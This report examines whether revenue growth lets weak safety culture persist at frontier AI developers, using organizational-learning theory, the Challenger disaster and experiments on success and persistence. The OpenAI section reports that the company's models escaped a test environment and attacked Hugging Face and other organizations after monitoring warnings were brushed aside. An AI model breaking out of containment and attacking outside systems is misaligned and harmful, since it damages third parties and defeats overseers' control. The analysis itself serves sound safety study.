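# Whether commercial success lets weak safety culture persist at frontier AI developers

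## What commercial success and safety culture mean at an AI developer

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. In the past few years, their revenue and valuations have risen steeply, while some of their employees have complained that safety practice is weak. Critics often link the two, arguing that a company has less reason to fix its problems when money comes in easily. This causal claim may be false, because money also pays for safety work, and a company that runs short of it may cut corners.

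### OpenAI in 2026

Some months before July 2026, two employees of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, emailed executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives answered that testing had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time, The New York Times reported in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, along with other organizations.

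OpenAI took in $10 billion in the quarter of the break-in, its highest quarterly revenue yet and almost three times the figure of a year before (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). Then, around the start of October, David Robinson, who says he led the writing of the safety reports for OpenAI's major launches, resigned and wrote that the company's "culture is broken." Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) relays his essay and OpenAI's answer that it keeps improving its safeguards. Three other employees said OpenAI had used pretexts to fire them for speaking up about safety or working with outside researchers. The company told NPR that they had mishandled sensitive information (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026).

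The timing of OpenAI's growth complicates the idea that commercial success made correction less likely. Nearly tripling its revenue in a year could have made it easier for the company to ignore two worried employees. But in the second quarter, roughly when executives would have received the warnings, revenue grew by only 18%, to $6.7 billion, and Anthropic overtook OpenAI for the first time. The Information, in *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*, described the later jump as a rebound from slower growth. So the executives who answered a safety warning with a release date were probably watching a rival pass them. Joshua Saxe, chief technology officer of the security firm Abundant Security, cited both causes: OpenAI had expanded at startling speed over four years, and it cared more about beating competitors than about protecting its own infrastructure (remark from the Times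 report, carried by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026)). Growth and rivalry are separate explanations, though, and they call for different remedies.

### Safety culture

The term "safety culture" comes from the nuclear industry. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the International Atomic Energy Agency, used it in its 1986 report on the Chernobyl accident. In 1991 the group defined it as the characteristics and attitudes, in organizations and individuals, which ensure that safety issues at a nuclear plant receive, as an overriding priority, "the attention warranted by their significance". The group divided safety culture into the framework that managers set up and the attitude of staff at every level in working within it.

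Read strictly, the 1991 definition covers only good safety culture, so a careless firm has none. Comparing firms requires a definition that allows for degrees. Safety culture can then mean the shared habits that determine how much weight an organization gives to safety when safety takes money or time. Under this definition, whether a company runs a test that would delay a launch is much better evidence of its habits than whether it takes a precaution that requires neither money nor time.

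Spending on safety is different from safety culture, though companies often present it as evidence of it. A developer can pay a large team to red-team its models (attack them in search of faults) and still give the team no power over a release. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) suggests that safety staff may write up what they find without any authority to change the outcome.

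Safety research is also distinct from safety culture. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, point out that most work on AI safety tries to improve a component, for example through better benchmarks or alignment training, which shapes how a model behaves. Such work can establish that a model refuses dangerous requests, but not what managers will do with a bad test result the week before a launch. Kroll and colleagues also dismiss questions about dangers from hypothetical future AI as a distraction. Many researchers at these companies would reject that view, but the distinction between a safe component and a safe organization does not depend on it.

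The third is written policy. Barkett and colleagues argue that an organization can complete every one of its safety procedures and still drift toward disaster. Their clearest example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986. Engineers had recorded erosion in the rubber seals of the booster rockets for years. Each safe return made the erosion look more tolerable, until the people who urged caution had to prove that a launch was unsafe. Earlier, the people who wanted to launch had to prove that it was safe. NASA had mature procedures throughout. The sociologist Diane Vaughan named this process, in which breaches of a safety norm come to count as normal because nothing bad has followed, the normalization of deviance.

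The OpenAI emails are evidence about culture in this narrow sense because they record a choice between monitoring and a deadline. However, they record only one exchange, which isn't enough to establish a habit.

### Four kinds of commercial success

"Commercial success" can refer to revenue growth, profit, valuation (what investors think the company is worth) or access to capital (how easily the company can raise cash). These measures tend to move together in old industries, but they have diverged at the leading AI developers.

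| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17 billion | $10 billion |
| Change on a year earlier | about twelvefold | almost threefold |
| Change on the previous quarter | up about 47% | up almost 50% |
| Adjusted operating margin | 15% | −109% |
| Source | Nolan | Dina |

Anthropic's figures come from its filing for a stock market listing, as summarized in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Revenue had grown from $1.4 billion a year earlier, but the company made an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million the quarter before. It attributed the loss mainly to computing power bought at short notice, and also to $2 billion of charges for matching employees' donations. The adjusted margin in the table is positive because it excludes those charges and stock-based pay. The net loss was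 $23.3 billion, but most of it was an accounting charge that arose because the company's success had raised the value of its convertible notes, a form of debt that can turn into shares.

OpenAI's losses are much larger. Its adjusted operating loss rose from $10.1 billion in the second quarter to $10.9 billion, though its loss per dollar of revenue fell from about $1.50 to about $1.09. The adjusted figure excludes $2.6 billion of stock-based pay, according to *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial site 金融界 that relays the Wall Street Journal. Including that pay brings the loss to about $13.5 billion. The two companies' revenues are also not directly comparable, because Anthropic counts sales made through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales.

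Anthropic and OpenAI have drawn their capital from investors rather than from profits. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. In November it raised another $81.3 billion by listing its shares, and its market value briefly exceeded $2 trillion on the first day of trading, as CBS News reported in *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). OpenAI was preparing its own listing at a valuation in the trillions. Both companies therefore have growth, high valuations and capital, but OpenAI has no profit on any measure and Anthropic has one only after adjustment. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI teams differ because they belong to companies with very profitable advertising businesses.

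Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. EconoTimes, in *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026), reports another $150 billion to $175 billion of expected computing payments that the total excludes. At the third quarter's rate, $895 billion is about thirteen years of revenue. The payments are spread over many years, but Anthropic can hardly meet them without growing a great deal more. The company is therefore a spectacular success compared with last year, but most of the growth it needs to meet its obligations is still to come. Whether its managers count this as success depends largely on their aspiration level, the line they draw between success and failure.

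### Four claims about money and safety

This report tests the shielding claim, which is that good commercial results make a firm respond less to a given safety warning. Counting ignored warnings would not test this, because a growing company has more users and products and so receives more warnings. The number it ignores would rise even if nobody's attitude had changed. Testing the claim means comparing how firms respond to similar warnings in good and bad years. If they act as quickly and thoroughly in good years as in bad ones, the claim is wrong.

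The opposing resources claim is that good results make a firm safer because it can afford safety. If so, accidents should become rarer as profit margins rise. This prediction needs adapting for AI developers, because they can pay for safety staff with investors' cash as well as with profit. OpenAI's margin of −109% is therefore little evidence of whether it could afford to monitor a test.

The shielding and resources claims can both be true of the same firm. A rich company might have better equipment but respond worse to warnings, and its accident record would show only the net effect. A finding that profitable firms have fewer accidents therefore supports the resources claim without refuting the shielding claim. Testing the shielding claim requires evidence about how firms respond to warnings.

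The pressure claim is that rivalry and nearly missed targets harm safety, whatever a firm's revenue. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) gives a version that circulates among industry insiders, in which investors have valued OpenAI and Anthropic so highly that both must keep releasing better models to justify their valuations, and must outpace competitors to earn back what they spend. Some staff agree. In November, researchers at both companies accused management of putting the race above safety, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* (The New Voice of Ukraine, 2026), which relays a report by Axios. If the pressure claim is right, safety should suffer most at firms that are just short of a target or closely matched with a rival. The claim fails if firms with a comfortable lead behave just as badly.

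The pressure and shielding claims lead to opposite predictions about a developer that is well ahead of its plan and its competitors. Its managers should be least willing to listen to safety concerns if the shielding claim is right, but have time to listen if the pressure claim is right. The predictions are reversed for a developer that has just fallen behind. OpenAI in the spring of 2026 looks more like the second developer, so it may not be a good illustration of shielding. But its revenue was still growing, and nobody outside the company knows whether its executives judged its success by that growth or against its plan and competitors.

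The last claim, market discipline, is that customers, staff and investors reward safe firms, so success is partly a sign of safety. It implies that unsafe firms lose customers and eventually go out of business. The third quarter of 2026 provides a first, rather weak test. OpenAI's models attacked another company in July, yet OpenAI's revenue rose by almost half that quarter. Its president, Greg Brockman, said that its business with enterprises, which one would expect to care most about security, had doubled. New models and steep price cuts explain some of this growth, and large customers do not change supplier in a few weeks. If the growth continued through several years of similar incidents, it would be strong evidence against the claim.

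### When a weakness persists

A weakness persists only if people in the organization know of it, or could with ordinary effort, and the organization does not correct it. Every organization also has faults that nobody has found yet, and it would be unfair to blame those on culture. Even disasters commonly believed to be freak accidents can meet this condition. Kroll and colleagues write that closer study of disasters such as Chernobyl, Bhopal and *Challenger* found that people had known the hazards well beforehand and that social, political and economic factors had kept organizations from acting. At OpenAI, the two employees' emails meet the part of the condition about knowledge. So do the reports of independent researchers who found flaws that exposed staff messages and internal code, and who say the company dismissed them at first.

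Whether OpenAI failed to correct the weakness depends on the period considered. According to the employees, the company added no safeguards between the emails and the break-in. After the break-in, it took the costly steps of pausing training of its most advanced models and announcing that it would not release one of them, GPT-6.1 Astra. The claim that commercial success shields weak safety culture therefore has to be about how long correction is delayed and how much harm it takes to end the delay, since almost any firm will act after a public disaster.

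Robinson described OpenAI's method as trial and error, in which the company releases systems, looks for problems and repairs its safeguards in response. He argued that this approach "guarantees periodic failures". A company that works this way can fix every individual fault without changing the habit that let each one through, and outsiders would find this hard to distinguish from honest learning. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty in their own evidence. As a partial test, they propose that a revision of safety policy suggests learning if it follows new safety information and drift if it follows a competitor's moves. The test does not settle whether OpenAI's pause reflected learning, because the new safety information arrived at the same time as a worldwide argument about the company.

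## Why organizations stop looking for faults when results are good

Most explanations of complacency in successful firms go back to *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), by Richard Cyert and James March. In their account, managers mostly follow routines because they have neither the time nor the information to work out the best course every day. Managers look for faults when something seems wrong, and what seems wrong depends on what they expected.

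### How a shortfall starts a search

Managers set an aspiration level for a measurable goal, such as sales or profit, and compare the result with it at the end of each period. If the result is high enough, they carry on as before. If it falls short, they look for the cause and a remedy, which Cyert and March called problemistic search. They stop when they find a remedy that seems likely to bring results back up to the aspiration level, even if a better one exists.

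Levitt and March (1988), in *Organizational Learning*, observe that organizations distinguish more sharply between success and failure than between degrees of either, so a firm that beats its aspiration level (the result it counts as success) by 1% carries on much like one that beats it by 50%. When a firm falls short, managers can close the gap without finding its cause. According to Levinthal and March (1993), in *The Myopia of Learning*, they can cut slack (resources beyond what the firm needs to keep running) or lower the aspiration level, and either step removes the reason to look for the cause.

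When managers do search for a fault, they start near the symptom and near their current way of working. If sales fall, they look first at the sales department and at small changes in price. They look further only if these remedies fail. This saves effort when the cause is nearby, but a fault in another department can remain undetected after many such searches.

Firms have conflicting goals. At an AI developer, the sales staff want a model released this month and the security staff want another month of tests. Cyert and March thought that managers seldom settle such conflicts by deciding how much of one goal to give up for the other. Instead, they attend to whichever goal seems to be in trouble. Levinthal and March see a benefit in this, because people learn more easily from one change than from several at once. But nobody then examines how the goals affect each other. A firm can sincerely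 hold both goals for years and still cut testing whenever a launch is late, as long as safety doesn't seem to be in trouble.

### A worked example

The aspiration level moves with experience. Levitt and March report that theorists most often treat it as some kind of moving average of past results. A simple version is

A(t) = a·A(t−1) + (1−a)·P(t−1)

where A(t) is the aspiration level for period t, P(t−1) is the result of the period before, and a is a number between 0 and 1. The closer a is to 1, the more slowly managers revise their expectations.

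Suppose a is 0.5, a firm's revenue over four periods is 10, 15, 22.5 and 22.5, and the first aspiration level equals the first result. In the third period, for example, the aspiration level is half of 10 plus half of 15, or 12.5. The table also shows what happens if managers judge themselves by growth, starting from the first growth rate they observe.

| Period | Revenue | Aspiration level for revenue | Growth | Aspiration level for growth |
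|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | – | – |
| 2 | 15 | 10 | 50% | – |
| 3 | 22.5 | 12.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 22.5 | 17.5 | 0% | 50% |

The firm's revenue never falls below its aspiration level, so no search starts. Even in the fourth period, when growth has stopped, revenue is 5 above the aspiration level and would have to drop by more than 22% before managers saw a failure. If they revised their expectations more slowly, with a at 0.9, the aspiration level would be only 11.7, and revenue could drop by almost half before managers saw one. Whatever numbers are chosen, a firm will never fall short if its revenue never falls and its first aspiration level was no higher than its first result, because an average of past results cannot be higher than the best of them.

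If the same firm is judged by growth, it falls 50 percentage points short in the fourth period. Managers then look for ways to raise revenue, most obviously new products, lower prices and earlier releases, and an earlier release may well mean less testing. The shortfall gives them no particular reason to look for safety faults. *Where to Search?* (2018) identifies a related gap in the research. Most studies examine firms that miss very broad goals, and they do not justify expecting the search that follows to lead to the particular change under study.

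The shielding claim and the pressure claim can both follow from the same theory, depending on how managers measure success. For OpenAI, the slow second quarter of 2026 was a success by revenue and quite possibly a failure by growth. Its new models and steep price cuts in the next quarter are what one would expect from a company seeking more revenue, although a company might do the same without a shortfall.

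A firm can also base its aspiration level on its rivals' performance. Levitt and March point out that if every firm compares itself with the industry average, some will stay above it and others below. If firms compare themselves with the leaders, most will fall short most of the time, and Levinthal and March expect them to take more risks. A developer that measures itself against the fastest-growing company in its industry may therefore see its own results as a failure even if its revenue doubles.

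Rising expectations may limit complacency when results go up and down, as they do in most mature industries. Levitt and March note that if a firm's aspiration level follows its past results, though not too closely, the firm falls short of it at a fairly constant rate however well it performs. Expectations are a much weaker check during a long rise in revenue, because the aspiration level stays below the results for as long as the rise lasts.

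A firm could avoid this problem by setting an aspiration level for safety itself, though much depends on what it measures. If it aims for no serious accidents, every quarter without one counts as a success and ends the search for faults, even if the firm was only lucky.

### The wrong lessons from good years

Success can also lead managers to false conclusions. Levitt and March call this superstitious learning, in which people feel strongly that they have learned something but have mistaken which actions led to which outcomes. The name comes from psychology. *Superstitious Learning Revisited* (Zollo, 2005) recounts a 1948 experiment in which B. F. Skinner dropped food into pigeons' cages at regular intervals, whatever the birds did. The pigeons began to repeat what they had been doing when the food first appeared, such as pecking at one part of the cage or walking in circles.

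When times are very good, firms are prone to credit routines that did not cause their success, because only an exceptionally bad routine will lead to failure. Managers see success accompany everything the firm does, so they keep all of it. Levitt and March argue that such a firm becomes committed to routines that depend more on early, rather arbitrary choices than on evidence. For example, a young AI developer might release its first popular model after two weeks of testing because that was all the time available. The model might have attracted just as many customers after six weeks of testing, but the developer cannot repeat the launch to find out, and two weeks becomes its standard practice.

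Promotion makes the error worse at the top. Firms promote people with good results, and good results come partly from luck. Levinthal and March show that the people who rise have therefore had, on average, better experiences than they should expect in future. They tend to underestimate the risks they run and overestimate how much they control. Levinthal and March expect this "can do" attitude to be especially common in young, fast-growing organizations.

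Zollo tested a version of the idea on mergers of American banks. He was concerned that experience raises confidence faster than competence, particularly when managers cannot easily tell whether an earlier merger went well. He found that the more highly managers rated the success of their previous acquisitions, the worse their next merger performed, and that this relationship grew stronger with experience. The growth with experience matters because the basic relationship could simply reflect the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The effect was weaker at banks whose earlier acquisitions had been varied and at banks that systematically wrote down what they had learned. Bank mergers are very different from safety work, but like AI releases, they are complicated and their results are slow to appear and hard to judge.

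A firm can also become so good at an inferior method that a better one no longer seems worth learning, which Levitt and March call a competency trap. Practice makes the old method work better, so people use it more and get still more practice, while the new method performs poorly because nobody has used it enough. The standard typewriter keyboard is an example. The trial and error that David Robinson described at OpenAI would fit this pattern if the company has become so quick at repairs that careful testing before release looks slow.

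Levinthal and March describe another effect that makes such a method hard to replace. When people at one level of an organization adapt quickly, they relieve the people above them of the need to adapt. If engineers patch each fault within hours, their executives see that the firm is coping, and nobody asks why the faults keep getting through. The engineers' skill helps customers each time, but it also delays the change in policy that would make the patches unnecessary.

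People's beliefs about their past success also affect how much risk they accept. Levinthal and March summarize studies in which people were cautious when just above their aspiration level but took more risk as their success grew. People below that level also took more risk as they fell further behind, until they came close to ruin and became cautious again. Zeijen (2025), in *Signposts for problemistic search*, likewise treats the aspiration level and the survival point, below which the firm fails, as the two most important reference points. If this pattern holds for safety, modestly successful firms would be the most careful, and both highly successful and struggling firms would be more dangerous. That is far from certain, because the studies mostly concern gambles and business decisions in which the person choosing bears the loss, whereas much of the harm from an unsafe AI model could fall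 on others.

### How little a clean record proves

Rare disasters are especially hard to learn about from experience. Levinthal and March give the example of nuclear safety engineers. Nearly all of them will work for years without seeing a major accident, and they will probably come to believe that their plants are safer than they really are.

Suppose each release of a model carries the same chance p of a serious failure, independently of the others. The chance that n releases in a row go well is (1−p)^n. To find how large p could plausibly be after a clean run, set this equal to 5%:

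(1−p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 3/n when n is large.

After 20 uneventful releases, the 95% upper bound on the chance of failure per release is still about 14%. Any higher chance would have produced such a clean run less than one time in twenty. To bring the bound below 1% from its record alone, a developer would need about 300 uneventful releases. A developer with a 5% chance of disaster at every release would have a better than one-in-three chance of getting through 20 of them unharmed.

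Even these figures overstate how much a clean record shows about an AI developer's safety, because they assume that the chance of failure stays constant. Each new model is more capable than the last and can do more damage if something goes wrong, so a record made with weaker models is poor evidence about a stronger one. If only the last two releases resemble the next, the sample size is 2 and the upper bound on the chance of failure is 78%.

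Developers also have evidence from testing models before release, and good tests can justify far more confidence than a short record. The calculation applies to the argument, common in organizations under time pressure, that a precaution must be unnecessary because nothing happened the last time someone skipped it.

Small failures can supply some of the information that a clean record lacks. *Learning Through Failure* (Sitkin, 1992) recommended a strategy of small losses. Unlike an unbroken run of successes, a modest failure gets people's attention and shows them where their assumptions are wrong, while the stakes are low enough for them to discuss it honestly. Red-teaming can produce such losses on purpose, even while revenue is rising. Levitt and March mention another method, which is to work out in detail what might have happened in events that ended well. They warn that these hypothetical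 histories bring errors of their own.

But a small loss helps only if people treat it as a loss. Space shuttle engineers carefully studied many small losses before the *Challenger* disaster.

### *Challenger*, drift and calculation

The shuttle's booster rockets came in segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint against the hot gas inside. The design allowed for no damage to the rings. In November 1981, after the second flight, engineers found that gas had eroded one of them. They investigated, decided that they understood the cause, and judged the erosion an acceptable risk. When later flights brought back more eroded rings, they treated this earlier judgment as part of the evidence that the erosion was acceptable. They needed little justification to accept similar damage, and when they accepted worse damage, it became the new standard of comparison.

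Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the disaster, particularly criticized officials' claim that the rings had a safety factor of three. They based it on the worst erosion on certain earlier flights, which had gone about a third of the way through the ring's radius, and on experiments suggesting that a ring would fail only when it had eroded by a full radius. Feynman objected that engineers use the term for a structure that can bear three times the expected load without any damage. The rings were never supposed to erode, so the erosion was a sign that something was wrong.

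On the evening of January 27, 1986, with very cold weather forecast, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle *Challenger*'s boosters, advised NASA not to launch below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest previous launch. NASA's managers challenged the evidence, and Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers. Part of the trouble was that the discussion concentrated on flights with damaged booster seals, which showed no clear relationship between damage and temperature. The flights without damage had all launched at 66°F or above, and including them makes the relationship much easier to see. Cherry's *Challenger* uses the case to teach students the danger of judging a trend from only part of the data. The statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley later estimated that the chance of a catastrophic seal failure at 31°F, the temperature at launch, was at least 13%. The shuttle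 broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people on board.

Before the Challenger accident, the shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. By the calculation above, this record was compatible with a chance of disaster as high as 12% per flight. In an appendix to the report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), Feynman reported that engineers put the chance at roughly 1 in 100 and managers at 1 in 100,000. Shuttles flew 135 missions in all, and two of them, or about 1 in 68, ended in the loss of the shuttle and its crew.

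Diane Vaughan drew her idea of the normalization of deviance from this history. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she found that managers had mostly followed the rules, contrary to the popular explanation that they had knowingly broken them to keep to the schedule. They held the required reviews, recorded the erosion openly and signed documents they believed. What they accepted would have seemed outrageous to an outsider, but it was normal by the standards they had built up flight after flight.

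Vaughan's explanation is drift, in which people gradually stop seeing a danger. This differs from deliberate calculation, in which a manager sees the danger, compares it with the cost of delay, and goes ahead. The distinction matters for remedies, because a larger fine will change the calculation but will do little to influence a manager who sincerely believes there is nothing to be fined for. That manager needs contrary evidence, preferably from someone who has not spent years getting used to the problem. Commercial success could encourage drift by making existing habits look sound, and it could tilt a calculation toward release by raising the income lost through delay.

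In practice, it can be hard to tell drift from calculation. Drift usually leaves an open record of honest approvals, while calculation is more likely to leave concealment, or private estimates that differ from public ones. OpenAI's executives reportedly answered the two worried employees by talking about release dates, which sounds like calculation. But the executives may have found the deadline persuasive only because earlier tests with thin monitoring had gone well, which would be drift. The reported exchange doesn't show how dangerous they thought the tests were.

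Success also encourages people to change a system that works, a point that Vaughan's explanation leaves in the background. Starbuck and Milliken (1988), in *Challenger*, call this process fine-tuning. Engineers and managers have partly inconsistent goals, and both are trying to learn from experience. An engineer builds in a margin of safety. After a run of successes, the margin looks like waste to a manager, and trimming it saves time or money. If the next attempt also succeeds, the margin seems safe to trim again. Each step makes success a little less likely, and in Starbuck and Milliken's account the process continues until a serious failure occurs. At an AI developer, the margin might be a week of testing or a second team that checks the first team's results.

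That last part of their account is probably too strong. Starbuck and Milliken, like Vaughan, studied a program because it had ended in disaster. There may be many other programs in which engineers reduced a safety margin, saw a worrying result and restored the margin, and no commission would have investigated those. The loss of *Columbia* in 2003 makes *Challenger* look less like a fluke, since NASA had again grown used to damage that the shuttle's design requirements did not allow, this time from foam strikes, but both cases come from the same organization.

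A more important limit for the shielding claim is that NASA was a public agency, not a commercial success. Safe landings reassured its managers, while a tight budget and an ambitious flight schedule pressured them to keep launching. *Challenger* is therefore strong evidence that uneventful operation can weaken the response to a warning, and some evidence for the pressure claim. It does not show that revenue has the same effect. That argument depends on superstitious learning, in which managers come to treat good sales as proof that their way of working, including testing, is sound. Psychologists have examined parts of this process in the laboratory.

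### How a harmful practice can spread

Vermeulen (2018) argues in *A basic theory of inheritance* that a practice can persist even if it shortens the life of every firm that adopts it. If so, competition may not eventually remove dangerous habits along with the firms that have them, contrary to the market-discipline claim.

In his explanation, a bad practice spreads rather like a virus, which can flourish while harming its hosts if it reaches new ones before it kills the old. Firms adopt a harmful practice if they associate it with success, perhaps because it has quick benefits or because an admired firm uses it. They keep it if the causes of good and bad performance are too tangled for them to identify the harm. The practice persists in the industry if it passes from firm to firm faster than it destroys them.

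Vermeulen's main example is fertility treatment in Britain, where clinics must publish their success rates. Many clinics began turning away patients who were unlikely to conceive, which immediately improved their published rates. But doctors learned most from difficult patients. Clinics that treated more of them started with lower success rates but overtook the others after about 100 cases, roughly a year's work for an average young clinic. The difference took several years to become significant. The harm from turning patients away was slow and modest, and in the meantime the practice was easy to copy.

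He also built a simulation of an industry with 1,000 firms. Each has a 2% chance of going out of business in any quarter. Adopting the harmful practice lowers that chance to 1% for two and a half years, then raises it to 32%. Adopters survive 5 years on average, compared with 12.3 for other firms. Firms tend to copy their neighbors, and they may drop the practice if they see many adopters failing around them. The practice starts in a single firm and spreads to nearly the whole industry within seven years. After about ten years, the industry stabilizes with fewer firms, most of which still use the practice.

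The simulation shows that this outcome is possible, but not how common it is, since Vermeulen chose the numbers. There are also only a handful of frontier AI developers, so the failure of one or two could remove a habit that would have survived among a thousand firms. But their staff move between companies and everyone can see how quickly a rival releases its models, which makes copying easier. *Success and failure in behavioral learning* cites Haunschild and Miner (1997) as evidence that firms imitate behavior that led to success elsewhere but do not avoid behavior that led to failure. If so, rivals would be quicker to copy a fast launch that succeeded than to avoid repeating one that failed.

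Vermeulen's theory explains how a practice can survive even though it damages the firms that use it. Weak safety may persist even more easily than the practices he had in mind when a dangerous AI model harms other people but leaves its developer's finances intact, because the developer then suffers hardly any damage.

### What success can do for safety

Cyert and March's theory also supports the resources claim. Success creates slack, which can pay for duplicate systems, specialists who are not needed every day, launch delays, and research not needed for any immediate problem. Fine-tuning should be less tempting to a firm that can easily afford its safety margins. A firm short of money may be unable to fix faults it knows about.

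Whether slack goes to safety depends on who controls it. *A Behavioral Resource-Based View of the Firm* connects Cyert and March's idea with economist Edith Penrose's 1959 argument that firms with unused resources look for ways to grow that use them. Both theories allow for conflict within the firm over how to use the excess. At an AI developer, safety research most obviously competes with the next model, which can use almost any amount of computing power and many of the same engineers. A safety team with a protected budget and the authority to delay a release would be much better placed to benefit from good years than one that must ask for resources each time.

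Success also gives a firm more to lose. A company worth a trillion dollars has a stronger reason to avoid a scandal than one that expects to go bankrupt soon, and a reputation for reliability can take many years to build. A rational owner would therefore want more precautions as the business grows. This is probably the best argument against the claim that success shields a weak safety culture, because it applies to selfish managers as well as conscientious ones.

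However, the argument depends on how likely managers think a disaster is. Their expected loss is the value at stake multiplied by that probability. Suppose a firm triples in value, while a clean record leads its managers to lower their estimate of the chance of disaster from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. Their expected loss falls by 70%. If they had only halved their estimate, their expected loss would have risen by 50%, and they would have had good reason to spend more on safety than before.

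## Experiments on past success and near misses

Company records rarely show how much good results lower managers' estimates of danger, but in a laboratory, researchers can randomly assign people different histories and compare what they do next. Some researchers have varied participants' business success and observed whether they dropped a strategy that had stopped working. Others have told participants about a narrow escape and observed how much risk they then took.

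### Airlines and trucking firms after deregulation

For decades, the US government controlled which airlines and trucking firms could enter a market and what they could charge. It lifted the controls on airlines in 1978 and on trucking in 1980, and some methods that had worked well stopped working. Airlines had competed by adding flights and improving service, but could now gain more by routing passengers through hubs or selling cheap seats with few comforts. *The Paradox of Success* (Audia, Locke and Smith, 2000) used the change to test whether the most successful firms were the slowest to adapt.

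They followed 25 airlines and 125 trucking firms from five years before deregulation to five years after. Commercial success here means a firm's profit as a share of sales, compared with the median for its industry. They measured persistence by how little a firm varied after deregulation on seven financial and operating figures, such as an airline's marketing expenses per mile or a trucking firm's average length of haul.

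Firms that had been more profitable changed less. An airline whose past profitability was one standard deviation higher was 0.83 standard deviations more persistent, after controlling for size, mix of business and any change of chief executive. The figure for trucking was 0.24. Persistence also seemed to hurt firms financially, since profitability fell most at those that changed least, although the trucking result was only marginally significant.

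Very profitable firms tend to fall back toward the average whatever they do, though, and Audia and colleagues did not allow for past profitability when they estimated the cost of persistence. Their published correlations allow a rough correction. If P is persistence, C is the change in profitability and S is past success, the correlation between P and C with S held constant is

(r_PC − r_PS·r_CS) / √((1 − r_PS²)(1 − r_CS²))

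For trucking firms, the corrected value is (−0.12 + 0.25 × 0.44) / 0.87, or about −0.01. For airlines it is about −0.21, which could easily be chance in a sample of 25. So there is little evidence here that persistence did harm. The shielding claim depends only on the earlier step, from success to persistence, which the correction does not affect.

A trucking firm that was losing money may have changed because it could no longer pay for its old methods, rather than because its managers were more alert than anyone else's. But Audia and colleagues cite earlier research in other industries, in which successful furniture makers, software firms, hospitals, semiconductor producers and radio stations also changed less than others.

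### The telephone company game

Audia and colleagues built a computer game to see how success affects decision-makers. Each of 168 final-year students ran a cellular telephone company for 13 simulated years, starting with 7% of the market and aiming for 25%. The researchers randomly assigned the students to low, moderate or high success, and created these differences by giving the more successful groups better advice at the start.

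For eight years the market grew quickly, and the way to win customers was to buy licenses for all five markets open to the company and keep raising spending on advertising and sales staff. Then the government let companies compete across regions, and growth slowed. After that, price cuts and alliances worked best. The players had several warnings of the change, including an official notice one year ahead.

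In the game, persistence meant continuing to raise spending on advertising and sales staff, because the old strategy was one of constant increase. This is nearly the reverse of the measure for airlines and trucking firms, which counted stable figures as persistence. Players with more past success persisted more, with a standardized effect of 0.40, so success explained about 16% of the differences in persistence between players. Those who persisted most lost much more profit than the others.

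Most players noticed that the rules had changed. At the end, they rated whether the regulator had made decisions affecting the whole industry, and their answers averaged 5.3 on a scale from 1 to 7. Players who were more aware of the change persisted just as much as those who were less aware. This is close to the shielding claim, since the successful players appear to have received the warning and responded less to it.

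Audia and colleagues also measured factors that might link success to persistence. Just after deregulation, they asked players about their satisfaction, goals and confidence. They counted how often players paid for opinions from executives who had supported the company's founder and from those who had questioned his judgment.

| Measure | Correlation with past success | Correlation with persistence |
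|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with results | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| Confidence in the current strategy | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Belief in one's own ability | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Goals for next year | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Opinions bought from supporters | −0.09 | 0.05 |
| Opinions bought from critics | −0.18 | −0.11 |

When the researchers controlled for all of these and the total amount of information bought, the effect of past success fell from 0.40 to 0.12 and was no longer significant. Higher goals seem to have mattered most. Multiplying their correlation with success by their separate effect on persistence gives about 0.21, roughly half the total effect.

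That is some evidence against the idea that rising expectations limit complacency. The successful players did expect more, and they weren't complacent in the ordinary sense of no longer trying, but they pursued their higher goals by doing more of what had worked before. An AI developer with very ambitious growth plans could likewise work extremely hard and still never question how it tests its models.

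The evidence about critics is weaker than the other results. Successful players bought fewer critical opinions, but the difference was small, and players bought only 1.3 on average in the five years after deregulation began. The correlation between the number of critical opinions bought and persistence was −0.11, which could be due to chance. A clear effect appears only when comparing players who bought similar numbers of opinions from supporters, which suggests that the balance between critics and supporters mattered more than the amount of criticism.

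The game is also a flawed test of how success affects people. The successful players had received more detailed advice about strategy, and it had proved right, so they may have persisted because they trusted the advice rather than because success made them overconfident. Their companies were probably also richer, so they could afford larger increases in spending, which the researchers counted as persistence. Letting luck alone decide who did well would avoid the first problem but not the second.

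Audia and colleagues acknowledge that executives may behave differently from students, and that the findings may not extend to high-technology industries where change is continuous. Frontier AI is such an industry, and constant change might keep managers alert or make any single warning harder to notice.

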